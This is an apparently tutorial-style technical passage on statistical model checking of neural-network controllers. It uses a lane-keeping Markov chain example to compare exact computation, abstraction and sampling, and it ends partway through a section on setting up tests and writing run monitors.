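# Statistical model checking of learned controllers over long horizons

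## What is checked: a learned controller, its runs and a property over time

Statistical model checking estimates how likely a system is to meet a requirement. An analyst runs a model of the system many times, counts the runs that meet the requirement, and calculates from the count how far the estimate may be from the true probability. The system must involve chance, since otherwise a single run would be enough. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) cites case studies in hardware, biology and cybersecurity.

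The system of interest is a learned controller operating in its environment. A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that chooses an action at each step using a rule that came from training rather than from a programmer. For example, a network might take in a vehicle's position in its lane and return a steering command. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, call such a controller a policy.

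A single call to such a network is easy to examine by feeding in a position and reading off the command. A long run is harder to examine because each command moves the vehicle, and the new position becomes the next input. After a few thousand rounds, the vehicle may be somewhere nobody thought to test. A small error on each call is harmless if later commands correct it but may be fatal if they add to it, and a single call doesn't show which will happen. In *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) reviewed 18 papers on testing and verifying learned controllers and remarked that most work on verifying neural networks still dealt with single calls, as in image classification.

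### The controller and its surroundings

The surroundings are everything that the controller does not decide, such as how the vehicle responds to the wheel, the camber of the road, the wind and the other drivers. A post by the Stanford AI Lab describes how the two interact in a simulator. The system observes through its sensors and acts, while disturbances such as sensor noise, weather or the behaviour of other road users affect it. In that post, an adversary chooses the disturbances to make the system fail. This is a good way to find failures, but an analyst can learn little from it about how often they would occur without an adversary. Statistical model checking instead samples the disturbances at random, using the probabilities in the model.

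A *state* describes the loop at one moment, in enough detail that knowing the earlier history would not improve a prediction of what comes next. For a vehicle on a straight road, it might consist of position, heading and speed. A *transition function* is the rule that gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, from the current one.

So far nothing fixes what the controller does. A model that leaves this open is a *Markov decision process*: someone or something chooses an action at each step, and chance then sets the next state. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (2024) gives a compact definition with four parts:

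- a finite set of states;
- a finite set of actions;
- a transition function, which assigns to each state s and action a the probability P(s, a, s′) that the next state is s′;
- a probability distribution for the state in which a run starts.

Now put the controller in. If it always takes the same action in the same state, it is simply a function π from states to actions, and the chance of going from s to s′ becomes

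T(s, s′) = P(s, π(s), s′).

Once the controller fixes every action, the model becomes a *Markov chain*, a random process whose next state depends only on the present state. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes this step as resolving all the nondeterminism, meaning the choices that a model leaves open. If the controller picks its actions at random, the analyst averages the transition probabilities P over the actions, weighted by how often the controller takes each one, and again gets a Markov chain.

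Mazouni and colleagues distinguish feed-forward networks, which use only the current input, from recurrent networks, which also carry over information from earlier inputs. Two vehicles with recurrent controllers could have the same position and speed but steer differently because they took different routes there. Position and speed are then no longer a full state. Including the contents of the network's memory in the state makes the process a Markov chain again, though a much larger one.

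A *run* is one sampled sequence of the states of the controller and its surroundings, written s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It is also called a "path", "rollout", "trajectory" or "execution". The *horizon* is the number of steps over which the analyst judges the requirement.

### The lane-keeping example

A small Markov chain can serve as an example. A vehicle should keep to the middle of its lane, and its state is a single whole number, its deviation from the middle, which starts at 0. At each step the deviation rises by 1 with probability 0.2. With probability 0.8 it falls by 1, or stays at 0 if it is already there. If the deviation reaches 10, the vehicle crashes and the run ends. The chain therefore has eleven states, 0 to 10.

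The chain above could come from a decision process in which the vehicle can either steer back towards the middle or hold the wheel still. Steering back reduces the deviation four times out of five, and otherwise a gust or a rut increases it. Holding the wheel still might make the deviation equally likely to rise or fall. A controller that has learned to steer back at every deviation gives the chain above, while one that held the wheel still at deviation 5 would give a different chain on the same road.

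The probability of a stretch of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The stretch 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1 contains three rises and three other steps, so its probability is 0.2³ × 0.8³, or about 0.004. A run can crash within ten steps only by rising ten times in a row from the start, which has probability 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

This controller is good by any one-step standard. The deviation falls by 0.6 per step on average away from the middle of the lane, and a crash on the next step is possible only at deviation 9. Someone who ran only one-step tests starting near the middle would never see the controller fail.

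### Requirements on a whole run

A *temporal property* is a requirement that a whole run either meets or violates. For example, "the deviation stays below 10 for the whole drive" is a temporal property, while "the deviation is below 10" describes a single state. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) use the word *specification* for a description of how the system should behave, and count any violation of it as a failure.

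The requirement differs from the reward used in training. Training increases the total reward, or a discounted total in which later rewards count for less, so a controller may reach a high total by driving fast even if it sometimes crashes. A run either satisfies a temporal property or violates it, and high reward elsewhere in the run can't make up for a violation.

Temporal logic builds these properties from a few operators. In the table, φ (phi) and ψ (psi) stand for statements about a single state, such as "the deviation is 10".

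| Operator | Without a step limit | With a limit of n steps |
|---|---|---|
| eventually φ, written F φ | φ holds at some step | φ holds at some step from 0 to n |
| always φ, written G φ | φ holds at every step, without end | φ holds at every step from 0 to n |
| φ until ψ, written φ U ψ | ψ holds at some step, and φ holds at every step before it | ψ holds at some step from 0 to n, and φ holds at every step before it |

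"Until" is the basic operator, and the other two can be defined from it. "Eventually φ" is the same as "true until φ", because "true" holds at every step and so puts no condition on the earlier ones. "Always φ" is the same as "it is not the case that eventually not φ". "Until" is stricter here than in everyday use, because "φ until ψ" requires ψ to happen. A parked car satisfies "always not crashed", so an analyst who also wants to know whether the car arrives will check "not crashed until at the goal".

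With a probability attached, that requirement might look like this, where ¬ means "not":

P≥0.99 [ ¬crash U≤1000 goal ]

The formula means that, with probability at least 0.99, the vehicle reaches its goal within 1,000 steps and does not crash before it gets there. The part inside the brackets is a temporal property, which is true or false of a single run. The P≥0.99 in front turns it into a claim about the Markov chain, that runs with this property have a total probability of at least 0.99. A single run cannot show whether that claim is true, so a checker that works from runs needs many of them.

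### Sample, judge, infer

Model checking in general means testing a formal model of a system against a formally stated requirement. Where chance is involved, a probabilistic model checker can compute the probability of a temporal property numerically, from the transition function. The statistical variant replaces the computation with sampling. The manual of PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, lays the procedure out in a page on the subject, PRISM's *Statistical Model Checking*, and it comes to three steps:

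1. Sample: generate a large number of random runs of the model.
2. Judge: decide for each run whether the property is true of it.
3. Infer: turn the verdicts into an approximate probability, together with a statement of how wrong it may be.

The simplest estimate is the fraction of runs that have the property. Its error is usually reported as a confidence interval, a range around the estimate calculated by a method of known reliability. Without the interval, the fraction is of little use, since 3 crashes in 100 runs and 3,000 crashes in 100,000 give the same estimate, but the second is much more reliable.

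Budde and colleagues credit two papers with founding statistical model checking. In *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (2002), Younes and Simmons proposed a procedure that requires only the ability to generate sample runs of a system. It tests whether the probability of a property reaches a given threshold, and the user limits in advance the chance of rejecting a true claim and the chance of accepting a false one. In *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking* (2004), Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues estimated the probability itself. They considered it an advantage that the user knows the number of runs beforehand, whereas Younes and Simmons's procedure keeps sampling until the evidence suffices. Lassaigne and Peyronnet (2008) date the start of their own work on such approximations to 2001. The name was in print by 2004, in the title of *Statistical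 Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems*. That paper also notes that sampling is less accurate than numerical computation and that its guarantees hold only with some probability.

Sampling can handle very large models because a sampler holds only one run in memory at a time, however many states the model has. Hérault and colleagues compared their tool with PRISM's numerical engine on the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle in which diners around a table compete for shared forks. With 5 philosophers, PRISM took less than a second and the sampler took 56 seconds. With 25, the model had about 10²⁴ states, and PRISM took 2,470 seconds while the sampler took 531. With 30, PRISM ran out of memory on the workstation, which had 512 megabytes, while the sampler finished in 823 seconds. That machine is long obsolete, and the sampler gave a weaker answer, with an allowed error of 0.01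 and runs of only 55 steps in the case of 25 philosophers. Still, numerical computation can be expected to be faster on small models and to become impossible at some size.

Statistical model checking also suits learned controllers because it doesn't require looking inside the network, which can therefore have any architecture. Mazouni and colleagues describe a version called deep statistical model checking, in which the simulator calls the network at each step, takes the action it returns, and draws the next state at random. The method does need an executable model of the controller's surroundings, and the resulting probability applies to the controller in that model.

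A run is simple to judge when the property has a step limit. For "φ until ψ" within n steps, Younes and Simmons extend the run until ψ becomes true, φ becomes false or the limit passes, which settles the verdict for that run. Their limits are in clock time, but steps work the same way. They left out the unlimited operators because a simulation has to stop somewhere. Without a limit, a crash at step 412 still proves "eventually crash" true of a run, but no number of safe steps proves it false, since the crash may still come.

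Hérault and colleagues call a property *monotone* if, once it is true of the beginning of a run, it stays true however the run continues. "Eventually crash" is monotone, so the probability of a crash within n steps is a lower bound on the probability of a crash at any time, and this bound never falls as n grows. It is much harder to say how large n must be before the bound is close to the true probability, and they regard this as the main problem of their method.

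In the lane-keeping example all three steps are short. To sample a run with a horizon of 1,000, a computer draws up to 1,000 random numbers between 0 and 1, raises the deviation by 1 whenever the number is below 0.2, lowers it otherwise (never past 0), and stops early if the deviation reaches 10. The verdict is "crash" or "no crash". The fraction of crashes among many such runs estimates

P [ F≤1000 deviation = 10 ],

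the probability that the deviation is 10 at some step from 0 to 1,000. The same recipe serves for any other horizon, at the cost of longer runs. If the vehicle takes ten steps a second, 1,000 steps are under two minutes of driving, 10,000 are about a quarter of an hour, and 1,000,000 are a little more than a day. How likely is a crash within each of the three?

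## Predicting long-run behaviour exactly from a known transition function

Because the transition function is known and the model has only eleven states, an analyst can calculate the crash probabilities without sampling any runs. They are about 0.0004, 0.0043 and 0.35 at the three horizons.

### Solving the lane-keeping example

One way is to work backwards from the end of the horizon. Write x(i, k) for the probability that a vehicle at deviation i crashes within the next k steps. At deviation 10 it has already crashed, so x(10, k) = 1 for every k. With no steps left, x(i, 0) = 0 at every other deviation. Otherwise the next step takes the vehicle outwards with probability 0.2 and back with probability 0.8, so

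x(i, k) = 0.2 · x(i + 1, k − 1) + 0.8 · x(i − 1, k − 1),

except that a vehicle at 0 stays at 0 instead of moving to −1. Each extra step of the horizon costs twenty multiplications. A horizon of 1,000,000 therefore costs 20 million, which a laptop gets through in about a second, and the result covers every starting deviation at once.

This recursion gives the numbers but doesn't show where they come from. For that it helps to cut a run into excursions. An excursion starts when the deviation goes from 0 to 1, and it ends when the vehicle is back at 0 or has crashed. Let h(i) be the chance of reaching 10 before 0 from deviation i. Then h(0) = 0, h(10) = 1, and in between h(i) = 0.2 · h(i + 1) + 0.8 · h(i − 1). Rearranging gives

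h(i + 1) − h(i) = 4 · [h(i) − h(i − 1)],

so each gap is four times the one before it. The first gap is h(1) and the ten gaps add up to 1. Hence h(1) · (1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁹) = 1, and

h(1) = 3 / (4¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁶.

Fewer than three excursions in a million end in a crash.

Crashes are rare enough to ignore when calculating how often excursions start. Over a long run the vehicle goes up from i to i + 1 as often as it comes back down, so each deviation is a quarter as common as the one below it. The vehicle therefore spends three quarters of its time at 0, where one step in five starts an excursion, giving 0.15 excursions per step. Multiplying this by h(1) gives the *failure rate per step*, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. It is about 4.3 × 10⁻⁷, or one crash in 2.3 million steps, which is about 65 hours of driving at ten steps a second.

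The probability of a crash within n steps is close to 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, where r is this rate, which gives the three figures above. The formula overestimates the probability at very short horizons, because a run starts in the middle of the lane and needs time to climb. At ten steps it gives about forty times the true value of 0.2¹⁰. By 1,000 steps the error is below 2 per cent.

### Why the same calculation fails for most learned controllers

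The vehicle has eleven states because its position is a whole number and its controller has no memory. If the controller had 64 binary memory units, the memory alone would have up to 2⁶⁴ settings, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The recursion stores one probability per state, so at eight bytes each it would need up to about 150 million terabytes for each deviation. Actual runs may visit only a tiny fraction of those settings, but an analyst would have to identify which ones.

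Real positions and speeds are continuous, but an exact answer is still possible in some cases. If each step has finitely many outcomes, an analyst can follow every branch from one starting state up to the horizon, as Bacci and Parker (2020) point out in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*. With two outcomes per step, there are up to 128 branches after seven steps and about 10¹⁸ after sixty. The lane-keeping vehicle has just as many branches, but they keep returning to the same eleven deviations, so the recursion can handle all runs at deviation 3, for example, together. Two runs of a continuous system rarely reach exactly the same state, so their branches usually have to be followed separately.

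For some systems a formula replaces the enumeration, as h(1) did above. Results in complexity theory limit how general such shortcuts can be. They concern *reachability*, the problem of deciding whether a system can ever get from a given start to a given state. When each step has finitely many outcomes, the probability of a crash is above zero exactly when the system can reach one. A method that always computes this probability would therefore also decide reachability, so computing the probability is at least as hard.

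If time and precision are both unlimited, reachability is undecidable, meaning no program answers it correctly for every system. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) credits Siegelmann and Sontag with a proof for networks whose units are linear between a floor and a ceiling. Hyötyniemi later gave one for recurrent networks with ReLU units, the common kind that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into 0. The proofs build a computer inside the network. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) describes the construction for weights that are fractions. One neuron's value can hold a string of bits, and small circuits of other neurons read, add or remove one bit at a time. Such a network can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. Turing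 proved that no program can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever halt, so no program can tell, for every such network, whether a neuron that signals "halted" will ever switch on.

A network on a real chip stores each neuron's value with a fixed number of digits, so it has finitely many states. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) cites a proof that, with finite memory, some common recurrent networks can do no more than finite automata, which are machines with a fixed list of states. Reachability is then decidable by searching all the states, but this can take far too long. Deciding whether a program with n bits of memory ever reaches a given memory state is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in n. Every known method takes time exponential in n in the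 worst case.

Similar results hold for continuous systems at limited precision. *On the complexity of bounded time and precision reachability* (2016) treats piecewise affine systems, in which the state space is divided into regions and, within each, the next state is a linear function of the present one plus a constant. A ReLU controller in a linear environment can form such a system. Rounding every coordinate to a precision of 2⁻ⁿ turns the system into a finite graph. The graph grows exponentially with n, but an algorithm can decide whether a path exists between two states using memory that grows only as n². *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (2026) proves that reachability is PSPACE-complete for robust systems, roughly those in which tiny disturbances do not change which states are reachable.

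Even a single call to a network is hard to analyse exactly in the worst case. Guy Katz and colleagues showed that, for a ReLU network without any loop, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input satisfying one set of linear constraints leads to an output satisfying another. Every known method for this problem can take exponential time. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) showed that the problem stays NP-complete even for very simple networks.

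These worst-case theorems rule out a method that is fast for every controller, but they leave open whether a particular controller is easy to analyse. The proofs use networks that imitate Turing machines, and a network trained for lane keeping may well be simpler to analyse.

### Listing the states that runs can visit

If the states are discrete and the controller has no memory, a model checker often doesn't need the full list of states. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) start at the initial state, query the network for the actions it might take there, add the states to which those actions can lead, and repeat until they find no new states. They average the transition probabilities over the network's choices, as described in the first section, and check the resulting Markov chain with Storm, a probabilistic model checker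 like PRISM. The size of the network hardly matters because the method only queries it.

Gross and Spieker's largest model came from a simplified version of Crazy Climber, a video game in which a climber dodges falling objects. The controller had two layers of 1,024 neurons and chose its actions at random, with probabilities that depended on the state. Building and solving the resulting chain of 40,960 states took 1,313 seconds, almost all of it spent on building. The probability of an eventual collision was 1. When the controller always took its most likely action instead, the chain shrank to 8,192 states and the collision probability fell to 0. Over an unlimited run, actions the controller takes only occasionally can determine the outcome, so an analyst cannot safely drop them to save time.

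In another test, an agent had to avoid two moving obstacles on a grid. Its probability of colliding within 100 steps was 0.84, computed from a chain of 15,625 states. These results are exact, both for 100 steps and for an unlimited horizon, but they are for game boards rather than for systems described by positions and speeds.

### Grouping states into regions

For continuous states, the usual remedy is *abstraction*. The analyst groups states into regions, treats each region as a single state, and errs on the side of failure wherever the members of a region differ. Bacci and Parker's tool, called MOSAIC, works in five steps:

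1. Cover the starting states with boxes. A box is an interval for each variable, such as a range of angles and a range of angular velocities.
2. Bound the network on each box. The tool passes intervals through the layers and gets a lower and an upper bound on the output. It adds a final layer whose output is negative where the network takes a given action and positive where it doesn't. If both bounds are negative, the network takes that action everywhere in the box. If both are positive, it takes it nowhere in the box. If the bounds have different signs, the tool cuts the box in half and tries again.
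3. Move each piece forward. The tool applies the equations of the surroundings to the whole piece, once for each chance outcome. The result is a new box that contains every state that could follow.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the horizon, and count any box that touches a failure state as a failure.
5. Compute the bound. A box may contain pieces with different actions, and the model doesn't record which piece the system is in. The tool treats this as an open choice, which makes the model a Markov decision process, and a model checker computes the highest failure probability over all choices.

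Boxes may include states that no run would reach, but they never leave out a state that a run could reach. Bacci and Parker prove that, for every state s in a starting box B,

P(failure within k steps from s) ≤ Pmax(failure within k steps from B).

When the right-hand side is too high to be useful, the tool splits the starting boxes and computes again.

The tests used two standard control tasks, holding a pendulum upright and balancing a pole on a moving cart (cartpole). Both controllers had three layers of 64 neurons. Randomness came from a fault that executed an action twice with probability 0.2. The tool reached a horizon of seven steps on both tasks, while a training episode could last 1,000 steps. The pendulum model had up to about 160,000 boxes at first and about 225,000 after fifty rounds of splitting, and the cartpole model had up to about 75,000. On a four-core computer, the pendulum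 took roughly 50 minutes and the cartpole roughly 30. For parts of the pendulum's starting region, the upper bound on the probability of failure was 0, so the controller cannot fail within seven steps of starting there.

Their later paper, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), deals with controllers that choose at random. The states in one box can then differ in how likely each action is, so the model gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Such a model is an *interval Markov decision process*. The tool splits a box until the ranges are narrow enough, and the model checker assumes the worst value within each range. Besides rectangular boxes, Bacci and Parker tried octagons and more general shapes. With a limit of three hours, the lowest bounds they obtained were these:

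| Task | Hidden layers | Horizon in steps | Upper bound on failure | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a ball bouncing, large starting region | 2 of 32 neurons | 20 | 0 | 33 min |
| Follow a car without hitting it | 2 of 64 neurons | 7 | 0.031 | 152 min |
| Keep a pendulum upright | 2 of 64 neurons | 6 | 0.057 | 69 min |

They remark that these horizons were typically the longest they could check within the limit.

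### Why the bounds loosen with the horizon

The lane-keeping example shows how quickly grouping states can ruin a bound. Suppose an analyst groups the deviations into pairs (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9), with the crash on its own. If the analyst knows only that the vehicle is in the pair 2 and 3, they must assume the worse position, 3. From there the vehicle moves up to the next pair with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls to 2, which is in the same pair, so at the next step the analyst must again assume it is at 3. In the grouped model the vehicle therefore never moves back towards the middle, and it crashes as soon as it has risen five times.

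The bound on the probability of a crash within ten steps is 0.033, the chance of at least five rises, while the true probability is one in ten million. After 50 steps the bound is 0.98. After 1,000 steps it is indistinguishable from 1, while the true probability is 0.0004. The controller is useful because it steers back, and the grouping hides this. Each step adds a small overestimate of the risk, which carries over into the next step.

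A tool can avoid this by keeping a separate box for every branch instead of forcing the results into fixed groups, but the number of boxes then grows with each step. Bacci and Parker measured this trade-off in the 2022 paper. One of their options drops a new box if an earlier box already contains it. For the bouncing ball with rectangular boxes, the bound was 0.63 after 30 minutes with this option and 0.006 after 91 minutes without it. An analysis with octagons showed that the true value was 0, so a high bound is not evidence that a controller is bad.

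Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating probabilistic safety guarantees for neural network controllers*, reached a longer horizon by using fixed cells and splitting them only where it mattered. Their networks advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches, and each has five hidden layers of 25 units. An encounter lasts 40 one-second steps. The researchers identify two sources of looseness in the calculation. If the network might give either of two pieces of advice somewhere in a cell, the calculation assumes the worse one throughout the cell. If an outcome could lead to several cells, the calculation assigns all of its probability to the worst of them, as with the pairs of deviations above.

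In a simplified version with the other aircraft's vertical speed held fixed, the first bound on the probability of a near collision was 1.0, with 340,000 cells. Katz and colleagues then split every cell whose possible successors differed too much in risk. The bound fell to 0.372 with 2.3 million cells and to 0.0305 with 8.9 million. Splitting cells with conflicting advice as well lowered it to 0.0268, with 12 million cells and almost two hours of computing. The full version took about ten days on nine processor cores and gave a bound of 0.0605 for the worst starting state. Where they compared the bounds with 1,000 simulated encounters from the same states, the two were close. Using enough cells can therefore tighten a loose bound, but the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The aircraft networks have four inputs, and Katz and colleagues expect the method to fail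 for inputs such as camera images.

More recent work has not removed this obstacle. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026), which studies abstractions in general rather than neural controllers, reports an upper bound for a 60-step limit. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows how to build the probability ranges when the system's equations are unknown, using either a known limit on how sharply the next state can change with the present one or sampled trajectories. With samples, the guarantee holds only with some probability, which loses part of the advantage over statistical model checking. For networks in a control loop, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) still names passing a set of states through the network's nonlinear layers as the central difficulty. Since most verification tools expect feed-forward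 networks, *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses sampling for controllers with memory. Its method runs the controller to learn which memory states occur and estimates the rate of violations over those.

An analyst can remove the dependence on the horizon by finding a safe region that no step ever leaves, since the number of steps then no longer matters. Gross and Spieker credit Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) with the first technique of this kind for neural controllers. The technique gives a yes or no rather than a probability, and it couldn't help with the lane-keeping vehicle, which can crash from every deviation if it is unlucky for long enough.

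### When to compute and when to sample

Exact computation is the better choice when the model has at most a few million states and the controller has little or no memory. It is most useful when failures are rare. The recursion takes the same amount of computation whether the answer is 0.4 or 0.0000000004, while sampling the lane-keeping vehicle at a horizon of 1,000 produces one crash in about 2,400 runs. Exact computation also covers every starting state. From deviation 9, the vehicle has a one-in-four chance of crashing before it returns to the middle, but an analyst who starts every run at 0 would rarely see what happens from there.

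Abstraction suits controllers with a handful of continuous inputs and a requirement that covers a short period, such as the 40 seconds before two aircraft pass. It also suits claims that must hold for every state in a region, not just for most runs. Beyond tens of steps, or with images or a large memory as input, abstraction will probably give a bound near 1, which is true of any controller. Sampling is then the practical choice, since the number of states does not limit it. Neither approach protects against a wrong model. If gusts are more frequent on the real road than in the model, even an exact calculation will give the wrong answer.

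Before trusting a sampling program on a large model, an analyst can run it on a small one and compare its estimate with the exact value. On small benchmarks such as Racetrack, a driving game on a grid, exact computation also gives the best probability that any controller could achieve. For the lane-keeping vehicle, a correct sampler should give estimates close to 0.00042 at 1,000 steps, 0.0043 at 10,000 and 0.35 at 1,000,000.

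## Setting up the test

A sampler reproduces the figure of 0.00042 only if it simulates exactly the same lane-keeping vehicle. Altering the controller, the starting position or the disturbances changes the figure, sometimes by a factor of hundreds. Each variant in the table differs from the original in one respect.

| Variant | Probability of a crash within 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.00042 |
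| The controller holds the wheel still at deviation 5 | 0.0017 |
| The start is equally likely to be any deviation from 0 to 9 | 0.034 |
| The deviation rises with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2 | 0.046 |
| A coin toss at each step decides whether to steer back or hold still | 0.25 |
| The controller always holds the wheel still | over 0.9999 |

An analyst therefore settles the following points before the first run:

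1. Freeze the controller, including its memory and any randomness in its actions.
2. Choose the distribution of the starting states and of the disturbances.
3. Resolve every choice that the model still leaves open.
4. Write the requirement as a *monitor*, a small program that reads a run and answers yes or no.
5. Decide how to count runs that end in neither success nor failure.

### Freezing the controller

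A network changes throughout its training, so the analyst has to pick one version to test. Developers often pick it from the training curve, which plots the average reward per run against training time, but this curve can be misleading. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, in *PyDSMC*, measured controllers in separate runs at every stage of their training. In their examples, the training curve mostly lay outside the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reward they measured, and the version at the peak of the curve performed well below the best one. They explain that a controller tries out random actions during training, each point on the curve comes from few runs, and the network keeps changing while those runs come in. They also found cases where the curve was accurate, but these were rare and they had to look for them.

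Experiments with MoGym, a toolbox for training controllers and testing them by sampling, showed the same problem on Racetrack, a driving game on a grid. They tested a version of the controller after every 1,000 training episodes. Even after the reward had levelled off, the probability of reaching the goal swung between almost optimal and about 20 per cent. The best version reached the goal in 97.3 per cent of runs, compared with 99.99 per cent for an optimal controller. In a second task, driving through a city, the best version scored 86.57 per cent, slightly above the optimal 86.45 per cent but within the allowed error of 0.01. However, the highest of many estimates tends to be too high, so the chosen version should be tested again on fresh runs.

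Some developers train a network to imitate an expert and report how often the two agree. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) explains why a high agreement rate isn't enough, using Frozen Lake, a game in which the player crosses a sheet of ice with holes in it. A network could match the expert in every state but one and still do badly because its one wrong action leads into a hole. The paper recommends simulating both the expert and the network and comparing the results. The second row of the table shows a milder case, in which the controller that holds still at deviation 5 takes the same action as the original on about 99.9 per cent of steps but crashes four times as often.

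Freezing a version of the controller also means fixing the rule that turns its outputs into actions. For Gross and Spieker's climber, one rule made a collision certain and another led to none. The analyst should test the controller with the rule it will follow in use.

A recurrent controller also needs an initial memory state. Clearing the memory before each run represents a vehicle that has just been switched on. To represent a vehicle mid-drive, the analyst can use memory contents from earlier runs. Memory should not carry over accidentally from one test run to the next, because the usual confidence intervals assume that the runs are independent. If the controller keeps learning during use, its changing weights are also part of the state.

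### Starting states and disturbances

The probability of a crash can refer to one starting state or to an average over many. An average can obscure which starting states are most dangerous. When the lane-keeping vehicle starts at a random deviation, it crashes within 1,000 steps with probability 0.034, but about three quarters of that probability comes from starts at deviation 9. Estimating the probability separately for each starting state shows this, but takes more runs.

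If the analyst averages over starting states, each state should be about as common in the test as it will be in use. Training often uses a different mix. A developer may start many training runs in difficult states so that the network learns to handle them, and an estimate based on that mix would make the controller look worse than it is.

The disturbances need probabilities too, and the result can depend heavily on them. Raising the chance of an outward step from 0.2 to 0.3 makes the lane-keeping vehicle crash about a hundred times as often. Few analysts know these probabilities precisely, so it makes sense to repeat the check with a harsher value.

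Simulators draw their disturbances from a random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. If a program resets the seed to the same value before every run, then 10,000 runs from the same initial state are one run counted 10,000 times, and the confidence interval is meaningless. Setting the seed once, at the beginning, avoids this and lets others repeat the whole experiment.

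### Choices that the model leaves open

Freezing the network fixes only the network's own choices. The model may contain others, such as which of two drivers goes first at a junction or whether a pedestrian steps into the road. If the model assigns no probabilities to these choices, it defines only a range for the probability of a crash, from the lowest to the highest value over all possible *strategies*. A strategy is a rule that makes every choice the model leaves open. If the lane-keeping model left open whether to steer back or hold still, the range at a horizon of 1,000 would run from 0.00042 to over 0.9999.

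Many statistical model checkers still return a single number for such a model. They choose among the open options at random with equal probability, as D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*. For the lane-keeping model this gives 0.25, which is correct for a driver who tosses a coin at every step, but the analyst can infer very little from it about any other driver. Random driving is equally uninformative on Racetrack, where it reaches the goal with a probability below 0.1 from almost every starting cell. MoGym lets the network control one part of the model and resolves everything else at random. It warns the user when it does this, because a reader might otherwise mistake the result for a property of the network alone.

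An alternative is to try many strategies and look for the best or the worst. The difficulty is storage, since a table with one action per state would be far too large for a model with billions of states. *Lightweight strategy sampling* avoids the table by computing each choice when a run needs it. It relies on a hash function H, which turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. The procedure has four steps:

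1. Draw a random 32-bit number σ, which identifies the strategy.
2. Simulate the model. In a state s with k open options, take option number (H(σ, s) mod k) + 1.
3. Repeat with the same σ until there are enough runs to estimate the probability under this strategy.
4. Draw a new σ and start again.

Because H always returns the same number for the same σ and s, the strategy makes the same choice every time the model returns to a state. The strategy takes only 32 bits of memory, however large the model is. There are about four billion 32-bit identifiers, and D'Argenio and colleagues acknowledge that many interesting models have more strategies than that. They suggest using longer identifiers.

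Sampling strategies gives only a lower bound on the worst-case probability of a crash. Suppose that the worst of 100 sampled strategies for the other drivers leads to a crash with probability 0.2. The true worst case must then be at least 0.2, apart from sampling error, but it could be much higher because the worst strategy may not be among the 100. The lane-keeping model has ten deviations with two options each, which makes 1,024 strategies. Even 1,000 random draws would miss the single strategy of always holding still with probability 0.38. D'Argenio and colleagues regard this limitation as fundamental, because overcoming it requires knowing how likely a random draw is to hit an optimal strategy, and finding that out is essentially as hard as the original problem. A safety claim about all possible behaviour of the other drivers requires an upper bound on the crash probability, so strategy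 sampling can refute such a claim but cannot establish it.

Testing many strategies also increases the chance of error. If each of 100 independent intervals is correct with probability 0.95, all of them are correct with probability only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. To have 95 per cent confidence in all 100, the analyst needs confidence of 0.95^(1/100), or about 99.95 per cent, in each. This is the *Šidák correction*, and it applies when the strategies have separate runs. If several requirements share the same runs, the analyst can instead divide the allowed 5 per cent error among them, which is the *Bonferroni correction*. D'Argenio and colleagues need to compare both strategies and requirements because they look for trade-offs between requirements, such as making good use of a satellite without draining its battery. They obtained useful results on some models that were too large for the exact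 method in Storm.

In the procedure above, the choice depends only on the current state. Klauck (2022), in *On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning*, notes that under a step limit, a strategy that also uses the number of steps remaining can do better than any strategy that doesn't. For example, a driver should avoid a risky shortcut when there is plenty of time, but take it if they would otherwise miss the deadline. Strategy sampling can cover such cases if the hash function takes both the state and the step number as input.

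If there are data on how other drivers behave, the best solution is to use them to assign probabilities to the drivers' choices in the model. Otherwise the analyst should state next to the result how the tool resolved those choices. A crash probability of 0.01 "with other drivers choosing at random" is a much weaker claim than 0.01 "whatever other drivers do".

### Writing the monitor

The requirement now has to become a program. Take the requirement from the first section, that the vehicle reaches its goal within 1,000 steps and does not crash before then. After each step, a monitor for it goes through these rules in order:

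- If the vehicle has crashed, answer no and stop.
- If it is at the goal, answer yes and stop.
- If 1,000 steps have passed, answer no and stop.
- Otherwise, wait for the next state.

In Racetrack, a fast vehicle crosses several cells in one step, so a monitor that checked only where each step ends would let it jump over walls. The model used in the neural-network experiments therefore traces a line between the old and new positions and stops at the first wall or goal cell. Earlier versions of the game took one point on this line for each column the vehicle crossed. This gave too few points when the vehicle moved mostly up or down, and the results were sometimes odd.

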